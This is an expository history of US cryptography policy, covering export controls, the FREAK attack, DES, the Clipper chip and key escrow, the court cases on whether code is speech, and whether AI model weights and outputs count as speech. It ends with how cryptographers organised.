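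Companies could write a second, weaker version for export fairly cheaply, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. About half of American companies' sales were also abroad, so many sold one weak version everywhere. Tech Monitor reported that Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, explored a compromise called differential work factor. It gave the US government part of each key, so that officials had fewer bits to search than anyone else. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

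Karn described a similar effect in mobile phones. The American industry chose weak ciphers for its new digital network because they could pass export review. It at first kept the designs secret, partly because it feared that publishing them would break the law. In 1997 three researchers showed that an ordinary workstation could break one of these ciphers in minutes or hours. Karn thought open review would have exposed the flaw sooner. He blamed export controls most, but also industry politics and public apathy.

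It is hard to say how much sooner Americans would have adopted encryption without the controls. The FBI told the Academies' committee that export rules might well have slowed encryption sales inside the United States. The committee agreed that the rules had weakened many products, but noted that few people anywhere used encryption and many did not think about security at all. Estimates of the market affected ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the committee could not narrow the range. Lost sales are especially difficult to count because a foreign customer who expects a long wait for a licence may never contact an American company.

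### FREAK and Logjam

Some export-grade encryption outlasted the rules by 15 years. Websites and browsers of the 1990s had to support both strong and weak encryption so that an American server could talk to a foreign customer. After 2000 most engineers stopped using the weak settings, but the code often stayed in place. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack that exploited it, which they named FREAK, for "Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys". It works as follows:

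1. A browser contacts a website and asks for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes this into a request for export-grade encryption.
3. A server that still supports the old setting replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the 1992 fast track allowed.
4. A flawed browser accepts the short key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which by 2015 took a matter of hours, and can then read passwords and other private data. Servers often kept the same short key for a long time, so the attacker could do this work in advance.

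*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the flaw affected Android and Apple devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. In May 2015 researchers announced a related attack, Logjam, on connections that used Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key. It used a weakness in TLS, the standard that protects web connections, to force both sides down to export-grade keys, as the earlier attack had also done.

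Kehl and colleagues called the flaws a direct result of the decision to split products into domestic and export versions. That decision did produce the weak settings, but programmers had 15 years to delete them, and FREAK also needed a separate mistake in the browser. The policy's designers could hardly have foreseen either attack. Still, once a deliberately weak option is part of a shared standard, a government cannot remove it by changing a regulation, because thousands of separate operators have to switch it off.

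### The case for delay

Senior intelligence officials acknowledged that encryption would eventually reduce their ability to read foreign communications, and they wanted to delay this. As long as foreign ministries and arms dealers sent messages unencrypted, the NSA could read them. Licensing also let the agency examine American products in detail, sometimes including their source code, before foreigners bought them.

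By March 1996 a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign. But most were separate programs that users had to find, install and remember to run. The Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Many people who would never look for encryption would have used it if it came with their word processor. The Academies' committee therefore accepted that export controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad to a significant degree, though it could not separate their effect from lack of interest.

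Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, called the controls futile because anyone abroad could download strong encryption for free and criminals had every reason to do so. The committee conceded that major powers designed their own ciphers and that hostile states would not hesitate to pirate American software. The delay caused by the controls worked best on people who took little care over security, but those people may still have been valuable sources of intelligence.

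Wolfe had a better example in Netscape. On March 31, 1998, the company published its browser's source code with the encryption removed, as export rules required. Programmers in Australia and Britain put full-strength encryption back in, and the first version was ready 15 hours later. Foreigners could get 128-bit encryption in the most widely used browser without running a separate program.

Delay could also reduce the agencies' influence. If the controls helped foreign companies take over the market, the NSA would lose its early look at new products, and those companies would answer to their own governments. The committee warned that strict controls might eventually leave the United States with less influence over the world's encryption than moderate ones would.

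## Shaping the product: the Data Encryption Standard and the Clipper chip

Export rules could weaken American products, but they could not make anyone adopt a particular design. To promote one, the government could publish a standard and buy equipment that met it, without restricting what researchers wrote. It tried this in 1977 with the Data Encryption Standard, which stayed in use for more than twenty years, and again in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which hardly anyone outside the government wanted.

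### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, set technical standards for federal computers. After studies that began in 1968, the bureau decided the government needed a single cipher for its unclassified data and asked the NSA to help assess the candidates. A public call in May 1973 drew few responses, but IBM answered a second call in August 1974. The bureau consulted the NSA and chose IBM's design.

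Whitfield Diffie heard about the plan over dinner in Palo Alto that fall. Diffie (1998) recalled in *Foreword to Cracking DES* that he reasoned the NSA would not want a national standard it couldn't read, but would get "a terrible black eye" if it were caught endorsing a weak one. When the bureau published the proposal in March 1975, he thought the agency had solved this problem with a cipher that might itself be sound but had a 56-bit key just short enough to find by search. He first estimated that a machine costing $650 million could find a key in a week. After he and Martin Hellman had worked on the design, the estimate fell to $20 million and a day.

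Diffie defended that figure in August 1976 at a workshop that the bureau held for about twenty outside experts. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) summarised the argument that the machine's million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, would try all 2⁵⁶ keys in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. Diffie and Hellman put the cost at about $5,000 a key, which implies finding some 4,000 keys over four and a half years of continuous running. They expected that cost to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years, and they wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits.

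The engineers at the workshop thought the machine would be much harder to build. They priced the chips at $50 each instead of $10 and the whole machine at $72 million. They did not expect it to work before 1990, and gave it only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. They also sketched a slower machine that would try every key in three months, cost $13.5 million and be ready by 1982, and they gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Three months might have been fast enough for an intelligence agency interested in a few valuable keys, but the summary at the front of the report mentioned only the one-day machine.

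Manufacturers made a commercial case for the short key. They said the design was already close to the limit of what they could fit on one chip, and that a longer key might delay products by a year or two. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. In hindsight, a two-year delay looks small for a standard that lasted more than twenty years. Others at the workshop worried more about having no standard at all, because customers were buying secret ciphers, which one participant called "snake oil", with no way to assess them.

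The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) addressed the suspicion that the NSA had sabotaged the cipher. The committee found that the agency had not tampered with the design, that IBM had made all the decisions, and that the agency had certified the cipher free of any mathematical weakness it knew of. But it also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, the cipher's look-up tables. Johnson later wrote that the agency had wanted 48 bits and that 56 was a compromise. With 48 bits, Diffie's machine would have needed less than five minutes to try every key.

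The NSA pushed for the weakness that Diffie and Hellman had publicly identified, but it did not put a hidden flaw in the cipher. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought the standard would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years, which was a reasonable forecast as far as anyone outside the agencies can tell. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Spread over the same running time as Diffie's machine, the cost comes to roughly $90 a key, so the $50 forecast for 1986 was right about the trend but several years early. Nobody publicly built such a machine until 1998. Diffie expected people to keep using the cipher for decades even then, because they had invested so much in the equipment.

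### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up plans for a replacement chip, and that officials persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy a significant quantity of the new phones. AT&T recalled the old ones. The idea for the chip was older than AT&T's product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the standards bureau was by then called, told a Senate subcommittee that the concept came from the NSA and had been in development for about five years (NIST, 1994).

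The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, on April 16, 1993. It used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and a form of key escrow:

1. Two phones agree on a session key, which they use for one call.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own permanent "unit key". It puts the result into a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, along with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum for detecting a false field. It then encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips share.
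3. The phone sends the field before the conversation. The other chip will not decrypt anything until it has received a field that passes the check.
4. Investigators with authority for a wiretap record the call. A special decoder uses the family key to read the serial number.
5. They send the number and proof of their authority to two escrow agents, one of them NIST. Each agent holds one component of the unit key.
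6. The decoder combines the components into the unit key, uses that to recover the session key, and decrypts the call.

Each component was as long as the unit key, not half of it. Suppose the unit key is 1101 and one agent holds the random number 1011. The other agent holds 0110, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ and a 0 wherever they match. Comparing the two components in the same way gives back 1101. Someone who steals only one component learns nothing about the key, because every unit key is still equally possible.

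Skipjack had to stay secret for the scheme to work. If the NSA had published it, anyone could have built a product with the same strong cipher and no escrow. For the same reason the cipher came only in tamper-resistant chips, and at first only one company, Mykotronx, made them.

### The comments and Denning's defence

NIST asked for public comments and approved the standard despite the objections. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counted responses from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard. The total is a poor measure of independent opinion, because a campaign group had collected 225 of the comments by email and most repeated the same points. The industry responses are more informative. Fifteen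 of the 22 organisations objected to the secret cipher, and 19, along with seven federal organisations, complained that the government had not yet explained how escrow would work.

Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose a law to limit encryption. Documents released in 1995 made these assurances harder to believe. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an MIT course page, they showed that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the alternatives were outlawed, and that it planned to push for such a law.

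Dorothy Denning, a cryptographer at Georgetown University, was the scheme's best-known academic defender. She was one of five outside experts the government allowed to examine Skipjack. She reported in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (Denning, 1994) that they had found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than the older standard's 56-bit key. If computing costs halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for a search for a Skipjack key to become as cheap as a search for a 56-bit key already was.

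Denning also argued that Clipper would protect people from illegal government wiretaps better than anything they had, since most calls were not encrypted. With Clipper, a rogue official would need two people from each escrow agent to get a key, and would leave an audit trail. Her strongest argument was that escrow was easier to undo than to introduce late. The government could destroy the stored keys if escrow failed, leaving users with a strong cipher, but adding escrow after ordinary encryption had spread would be extremely difficult. This was a good reason for the government to act early, but not a reason for customers to buy the chip.

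### Blaze's finding

Denning's group had looked for ways the access field might expose users' keys and found none. Blaze instead looked for ways a user could defeat the field. He found that the receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false fields until one passed. The call would then go through with Skipjack's full protection, but investigators would find nothing useful in the field.

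*The New York Times* put the story on its front page in 1994. NIST (1994) responded that the chip still met its basic design objective, since users would get very secure communications and police could benefit from lawful wiretaps. This was true of people who used the chip as intended, but those were not the people investigators worried about most.

Kehl and colleagues call the finding the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thinks that it may have hastened the end but that the scheme would have failed anyway, and he is probably right. Criminals could already evade it more simply by encrypting a message with other software before the chip encrypted it again. NIST had told the Senate that investigators would not notice this until they had removed the chip's encryption. Unlike double encryption, Blaze's method also worked on calls to people with ordinary Clipper phones, who did not have to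 cooperate.

### Why buyers refused

Clipper's sponsors wanted a voluntary standard to become so common that criminals would use it too. Government purchases were supposed to start the market. But the standard was also voluntary for federal agencies, which could go on using the Data Encryption Standard that the government had just reaffirmed. NIST expected agencies to adopt Clipper mostly as old equipment wore out. It estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, however few people used it.

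Private customers had less reason to buy. The chip was supposed to cost about $10 in bulk, but AT&T's phones sold for more than $1,000 each, and callers could encrypt a conversation only if both had compatible phones. Meanwhile, computers were becoming able to encrypt data in software at almost no extra cost. Clipper required customers to buy special hardware, and escrow added risk without benefiting them.

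The government offered manufacturers one real advantage by letting them export Clipper products despite their strong encryption. But foreign customers had the least reason to want an American agency to hold their keys. When the Senate asked what would attract them, NIST said that the market depended on whom users saw as a threat. The foreign governments most likely to buy were those that had little technology of their own and did not consider the United States a primary threat.

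The Data Encryption Standard had none of these problems. Its rules were public, IBM licensed its patents free to anyone making compliant equipment, and banks needed a cipher that other banks would also accept. Buyers got something useful even if they suspected that the NSA could break it by trying every key. Only AT&T built a full product around Clipper, and NIST withdrew its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) as obsolete in October 2015.

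### The 1997 report on key recovery

After Clipper, officials tried to keep the principle of government access to keys and drop the features that people disliked most. The new version, called "key recovery", allowed private companies to hold the keys and software to replace the chip. The government used export licences as the incentive. Some researchers helped look for a workable version, and Silvio Micali of MIT and the company Trusted Information Systems presented alternative designs at a NIST workshop.

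Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, examined the idea in Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They concluded that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without key recovery. The trouble came from what governments were asking for, so a better design would not remove it:

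- **Secret access.** Investigators wanted keys without the owner's knowledge. This removed the person most likely to notice a theft or a mistake.
- **Speed.** American rules required agents to produce a key within two hours, day or night. An agent would have to check the identity of an officer from any of more than 17,000 American police and other law enforcement agencies, and then the court order, in that time.
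- **Stored keys.** A secure phone can destroy its key when the call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording. Key recovery requires someone to keep the means of decryption, and a large collection of keys is worth a great deal to a thief.

Officials had argued that businesses themselves needed key recovery in case an employee lost a key. The report accepted this for stored files. But the police most wanted to listen to phone calls, and hardly anyone needs to recover the key to a call, because the callers can ring again.

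The report did not try to show that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits to law enforcement, so it could not settle the policy question alone. But it put the burden of proof on the government. A second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), reported that nobody had published a substantive answer in a year. Companies had developed some products, but none met both the government's demands and users' needs for security and low cost. Abelson and colleagues agreed that small systems were easy to build, but the hard part was running a worldwide one without leaking keys, which nobody had tested.

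### How researchers reacted

Researchers had more freedom in these disputes than in the disputes over papers. Diffie attacked the 56-bit key at the bureau's workshop, and many papers on key searches followed. His suspicion of the standard also helped the field. It set him thinking about ciphers with a trap door, and he believed it may have led him to public-key cryptography.

The NSA was also more relaxed about Clipper research than it had been about Merkle's ciphers in 1989. Its staff briefed Bell Laboratories and let Blaze and a colleague post a summary online. The agency then invited Blaze to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a more advanced version of the chip, and agreed to let him publish his findings. He sent NSA staff his draft, and by his account they were "extremely good natured about it". Some AT&T executives were less pleased, but his managers defended his right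 to publish.

This did not make researchers more willing to accept the product. Blaze recalled relentless criticism of Clipper on the main online cryptography forum, and the experts who cooperated, such as Denning and Micali, do not seem to have changed many minds. The argument was no longer about academic freedom, so it drew in companies and members of the public who had never had a paper to submit for review. They could also resist more easily than researchers in the 1980s, because they could buy something else. But that required knowing what the government had done to the design, and buyers did not know this when the NSA later covertly weakened a standard.

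## The court cases on whether code is speech

Customers could refuse to buy Clipper phones, but the export rules were law. Anyone who wanted to put encryption code on the internet had to get a licence, risk prosecution or sue. In the mid-1990s three Americans sued, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. The Justice Department had reached much the same view about cryptographic ideas in 1978, but no court had ruled on the question.

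The lawsuits concerned source code, which a trained person can read. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that hardly anyone can follow. Source code is partly like a scientific article, and requiring a licence to publish an article is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. But it is also partly like a cipher machine, and sending one abroad is an ordinary export. The judges therefore had to decide how much the code's use as a tool should weaken its author's claim to free speech.

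### Karn's disk

The State Department let Philip Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook but not a disk containing the same source code. It rejected his last internal appeal in June 1995, and he sued that September. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him on every point.

Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the Munitions List, so Richey dismissed Karn's claim that the department had treated the disk arbitrarily. That left the constitutional claims. He assumed for the sake of argument that the disk contained speech, including the comments in the code, which are notes for human readers that a computer ignores. He did not decide whether code without comments would count as speech, but remarked in a footnote that source code is "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform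 a function".

He then looked at why the government was restricting the disk. Officials said the disk would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, and Karn did not dispute that this was their motive. Because officials were not objecting to any idea on the disk, Richey applied a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. The test required the government to act within its constitutional powers, further an important interest and restrict speech no more than necessary to serve that interest.

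Karn's best argument was that the restriction achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh it, saying that courts should not scrutinise the President's foreign policy decisions. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. If the government does not have to show that a restriction works, it will win nearly every case under this test. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after licensing moved to the Commerce Department.

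### Bernstein's cipher

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns an input into a fixed-length output, and nobody can work back from the output to the input. It cannot carry a secret message by itself, because the recipient could not recover the message. But two people who share a key can both feed it into the function, get the same unpredictable numbers, and use them to scramble and unscramble text. Bernstein thought this made the distinction in the rules absurd, and he wrote a cipher called Snuffle to show this. The program was less than four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

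Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program Snuffle, a paper about the program, and instructions that put the code into English. The department said he needed one for all three. In June 1995, after he sued, it said the rules did not cover the paper.

U.S. District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code was speech, and later that year she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. When the Commerce Department took over licensing, Bernstein added it to his lawsuit. In 1997 Patel struck down the new rules because they treated encryption software differently from other software. Her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

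On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district court's judgment by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority relied heavily on evidence of how cryptographers work. Cryptographers had told the court that source code let them state a method exactly and let colleagues compile and test it. The majority compared this to the way mathematicians use equations.

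Harold Abelson of MIT, later a co-author of the 1997 report on key recovery, described to the court an ancient method for finding square roots. One starts with a guess, divides the number by it, averages the guess and the quotient, and repeats with that average as the new guess. For the square root of 10, a guess of 3 leads to 3.1667 and then to 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Abelson wrote the method in English and then as a short program, and a reader could learn how to do it from either version.

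The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority disagreed because someone has to compile the code first. It also rejected the argument that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove code's protection as speech, reasoning that computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that this should not allow the government to require licenses for speaking.

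A licensing system for speech can still be lawful if it has strict safeguards. The majority took these from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship:

| Safeguard | Encryption export rules |
|---|---|
| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the President, and none on internal appeals |
| Prompt review by a judge | None |
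| The censor must go to court and prove its case | The majority did not need to decide whether this applied |

The National Academies had listed judicial review as an advantage of Commerce Department licensing, but the panel found that the rules did not allow it. Officials could also refuse a licence on the vague ground that an export was not "consistent with" national security and foreign policy.

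Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as a building tool that most people wanted for keeping their messages secret, not for learning from it. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas and might win a case about his own publications. But he objected to a facial challenge, in which a plaintiff attacks a whole set of rules at once instead of their effect on one person. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but thought Nelson had a point about the code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

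On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favour because its active judges had voted to have a larger panel rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules the following January, before the larger panel had ruled. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) states that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post the paper and the code. A later appeals court described the rehearing as moot, meaning that the judges had nothing left to decide. On either account, no appeals opinion in his favour remained in force.

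### Junger's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. Without one, he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but not an electronic copy if it included controlled software.

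Junger lost in the trial court, which thought that source code's function outweighed its expressive content. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It reasoned that programmers communicate through source code as musicians do through scores, even though most people can't read either. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges should consider the code's function when they decide how far the government may regulate it.

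The court left that harder question open. It said that national security could outweigh free speech, but that the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them. This standard was much stricter on the government than the one Richey had applied in Karn's case. The record did not settle whether the encryption rules met it, and the rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

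### What is binding

The Ninth Circuit panel ruled only on encryption source code as cryptographers use it, and only on a licensing system with almost no safeguards. It said that it was not treating every program as expressive, and that much software "surely is not". People often sum up these cases as "code is speech", which is broader than what the panel held. The panel might well have accepted a licensing system with firm deadlines and prompt access to a judge.

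The panel expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because Snuffle did not involve object code and nobody had given evidence about it. Commentators also misreport this part of the ruling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), for example, says that the court declined to protect object code.

The Sixth Circuit's reasoning was broader and drew a sharper objection. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, pointed out that any object is a good way to convey information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, but that does not make padlocks speech.

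The Third Circuit adopted this criticism in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. The company argued that all code is speech. The court answered that the First Amendment can cover code, but anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use expresses ideas. Otherwise even laws against ransomware would be suspect. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, and who is communicating what to whom through it, and why. The company lost because it had said too little about its files for the court to apply this test.

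| Case | Ruling | Force today |
|---|---|---|
| Karn (1996) | Assumed that the disk contained speech and upheld the export rules | One trial judge's ruling, which binds no other court |
| Bernstein (1999) | The licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint | None, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| Junger (2000) | The First Amendment protects source code, but security may outweigh it | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
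| Corley (2001) | Code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but the government could still ban its distribution | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
| Defense Distributed (2026) | Code counts as speech only if its use is expressive | Binding in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania |

Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are based in California, where the withdrawn Bernstein opinion would have been binding. Lawyers there can still cite its reasoning, but judges don't have to follow it.

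In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but that does not commit the Court to hearing the case.

### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever has them can run it. People write and read a cipher's source code, whereas training produces weights automatically, often billions of them, and almost nobody reads them.

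Rozenshtein argues that weights are therefore not speech in most cases. He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from the weights, which are a list of numbers, without running the model or analysing it by computer. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to protect the algorithms that people write to train and run models, which engineers discuss and students learn, but not the weights.

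There are some good arguments for treating model weights as speech. The Second Circuit, which decided Corley, presumed that even object code is speech when one programmer sends it to another, because a skilled person can get information from it. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, so they could make a similar claim. Weights might also deserve protection as scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are just as unreadable. Rozenshtein answers this second argument by saying that people mainly use weights to run models. This answer is closer to Nelson's dissent in Bernstein than to the majority, which protected source code without asking whether most people merely wanted to use it.

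The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil liberties group that represented Bernstein, makes a different argument, based on access. When the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, EFF objected that free expression now depends on such tools. It also said the government had acted without clear and fair standards, a complaint similar to the Ninth Circuit panel's about encryption licensing. Rozenshtein partly concedes the point about access. He compares a model to a video game, which the government could not ban even if its object code is not speech. But most people use AI models over the internet and never need the weights, so a right to use a model would not usually include a right to publish its weights.

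A developer could also claim that its model expresses the developer's choices. FIRE (2026), a brief from a free-speech group and its allies, argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including the safeguards in its model Claude. The group filed it in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, which had cut the company off after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The court temporarily blocked the sanctions. Anthropic can win the case without establishing that weights are speech, because the government also may not punish a company for its public statements.

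No court appears to have ruled directly on whether model weights are speech. An Anthropic customer's complaint against the June restrictions relied on the limits of the export and emergency-powers laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A Lawfare analysis that month called weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. If so, export law most easily reaches the part of an AI system with the weakest claim to be speech.

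A general right to publish weights therefore looks unlikely. A researcher who releases a small model to document a finding would have a much better case, especially under the Third Circuit's test. Mark and Scher think that even if weights counted as speech, the government could probably still require approval before release if the approval process had proper procedural safeguards.

### Model outputs

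People can read the text a model produces, but it is less clear whose speech it is. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the speech of the person using the model, much as they protect someone who pays to spread a political message. Readers have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda for the sake of Americans who wanted to read it. But speech normally requires someone who means to say something, and a user may not have intended or foreseen what the model wrote. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. Corporations have speech rights because, unlike models, they consist of people.

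In 2025, the first court to consider whether a model's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and the case then settled. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) thinks that many outputs clearly qualify. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes the judge's complaint that nobody had explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." More rulings will probably come from injury claims. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one from a pastor who blames a blood clot in the lung on a chatbot's medical advice.

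### Research papers

Papers have the strongest protection. In 1995 the State Department stopped claiming control over Bernstein's paper but still claimed control over his code. The Ninth Circuit panel said that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". Judges might still allow the government to stop a publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard from the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling on the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. The government did not argue that Snuffle met this standard.

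Mark and Scher think courts would apply the same standard to a law classifying AI research and presume it unconstitutional. Their view is somewhat more credible because they support such a law. They think the government might do better than it did against Bernstein if it persuaded a judge that a particular AI method is dangerous enough, or if a court gave less protection to research done inside a company than to academic work. Few courts have ruled on whether the government can classify research at all, partly because prosecuting a leak can mean revealing more of the secret at trial.

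First Amendment protections apply only against the government, so they do little for a researcher whose employer agrees to a request to withhold a paper. When Xerox agreed to withhold Ralph Merkle's paper, Merkle had no order to challenge in court.

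## How researchers organised and where they disagreed

Merkle had been in a stronger position in 1977, when he was a student at Stanford and had the support of the university's lawyers. Public cryptography had no organisation of its own then, so researchers who wanted to publish despite the government's warnings had to rely on institutions that existed for other purposes. They later founded some of their own.

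### Universities and professional societies

When Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE about arms-export law that July, the society replied that it knew the rules and that getting approval was up to "the person or company seeking publication", as Martin Hellman recalls in *Cybersecurity, Nuclear Security, Alan Turing, and Illogical Logic* (2017). This left the legal risk with the researchers and their institutions, in this case Hellman and Stanford. Hellman told The Peterman Post that he got a copy of the reply only because he was a governor of the IEEE group that published most of the papers.

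Hellman took the matter to John Schwartz, Stanford's general counsel, and argued in a memo that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security. He said he had tried to avoid areas that were sensitive for the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which they were. Schwartz thought publication was lawful and promised that Stanford would pay the reasonable costs of a legal defence, although it could not pay a fine or serve a prison sentence for Hellman.

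Schwartz was more worried about the students, Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, they were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their lawyers. A long court case could also end a new PhD's career, whereas Hellman had tenure. Both students still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after their parents became frightened. At Cornell that October, they stood silently beside Hellman while he presented their papers, so that the audience would know whose work it was.

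The professional societies could also negotiate, which individuals could not. They supplied most members of the study group that designed voluntary review, but they never agreed on how to treat it. Their positions ranged from the ACM's encouragement to the university professors' protest. In 1994 the ACM published its own study of encryption policy, *Codes, Keys, and Conflicts*, which the National Academies later used as a source.

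### An independent conference and association

In 1981 cryptographers began holding their own conference, Crypto. *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, a blog post by the cryptographer alinush, reports that the mathematician Neal Koblitz considers this an act of defiance. The programme, reproduced in *Big Brother in a Quantum World*, looks less defiant, since it included a panel on how to divide responsibility for national and commercial security, moderated by Whitfield Diffie and with an NSA official among the speakers.

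David Chaum, who organised the 1982 conference, proposed an international association in his opening remarks. Cryptology meetings had become so frequent that several people thought someone should coordinate them. *Accounts of IACR Formation* lists the seven members of the planning committee. Chaum was the only one at a university, four worked for companies, one worked for Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, and the seventh was the historian David Kahn.

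They called it the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). It was meant to coordinate and run meetings and keep members informed, and the early reports mention no plan to lobby. A committee with those employers would probably have struggled to agree on such a plan. But the association gave cryptographers control over their own programme. It was also international from the start, and co-sponsored a meeting in Udine, Italy, in March 1983. An American agency could not cancel a conference in Italy, although export law still applied to Americans who spoke there.

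### The cypherpunks and their allies

The programmers, engineers and activists who did want a political fight gathered on the cypherpunks mailing list, which started in 1992. According to Rogaway's *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), their central belief was that cryptography can protect individuals from the powerful. Many wanted privacy for ordinary people and openness from governments and large companies. They could write and give away software without asking an employer, a funder or a journal. When the government announced the Clipper chip in 1993, they planned a boycott of AT&T and organised media campaigns.

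Civil liberties groups had staff, lawyers and contacts in Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which took on Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center put experts on panels and testified against the Clipper chip. One online petition collected more than 50,000 signatures, which Kehl and colleagues call unprecedented for the time. In January 1994, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility organised a letter to the White House from more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates. Diffie, Hellman, Merkle, Rivest and Zimmermann all signed, so even politicians who knew nothing about ciphers could see that most of the field's founders opposed the chip.

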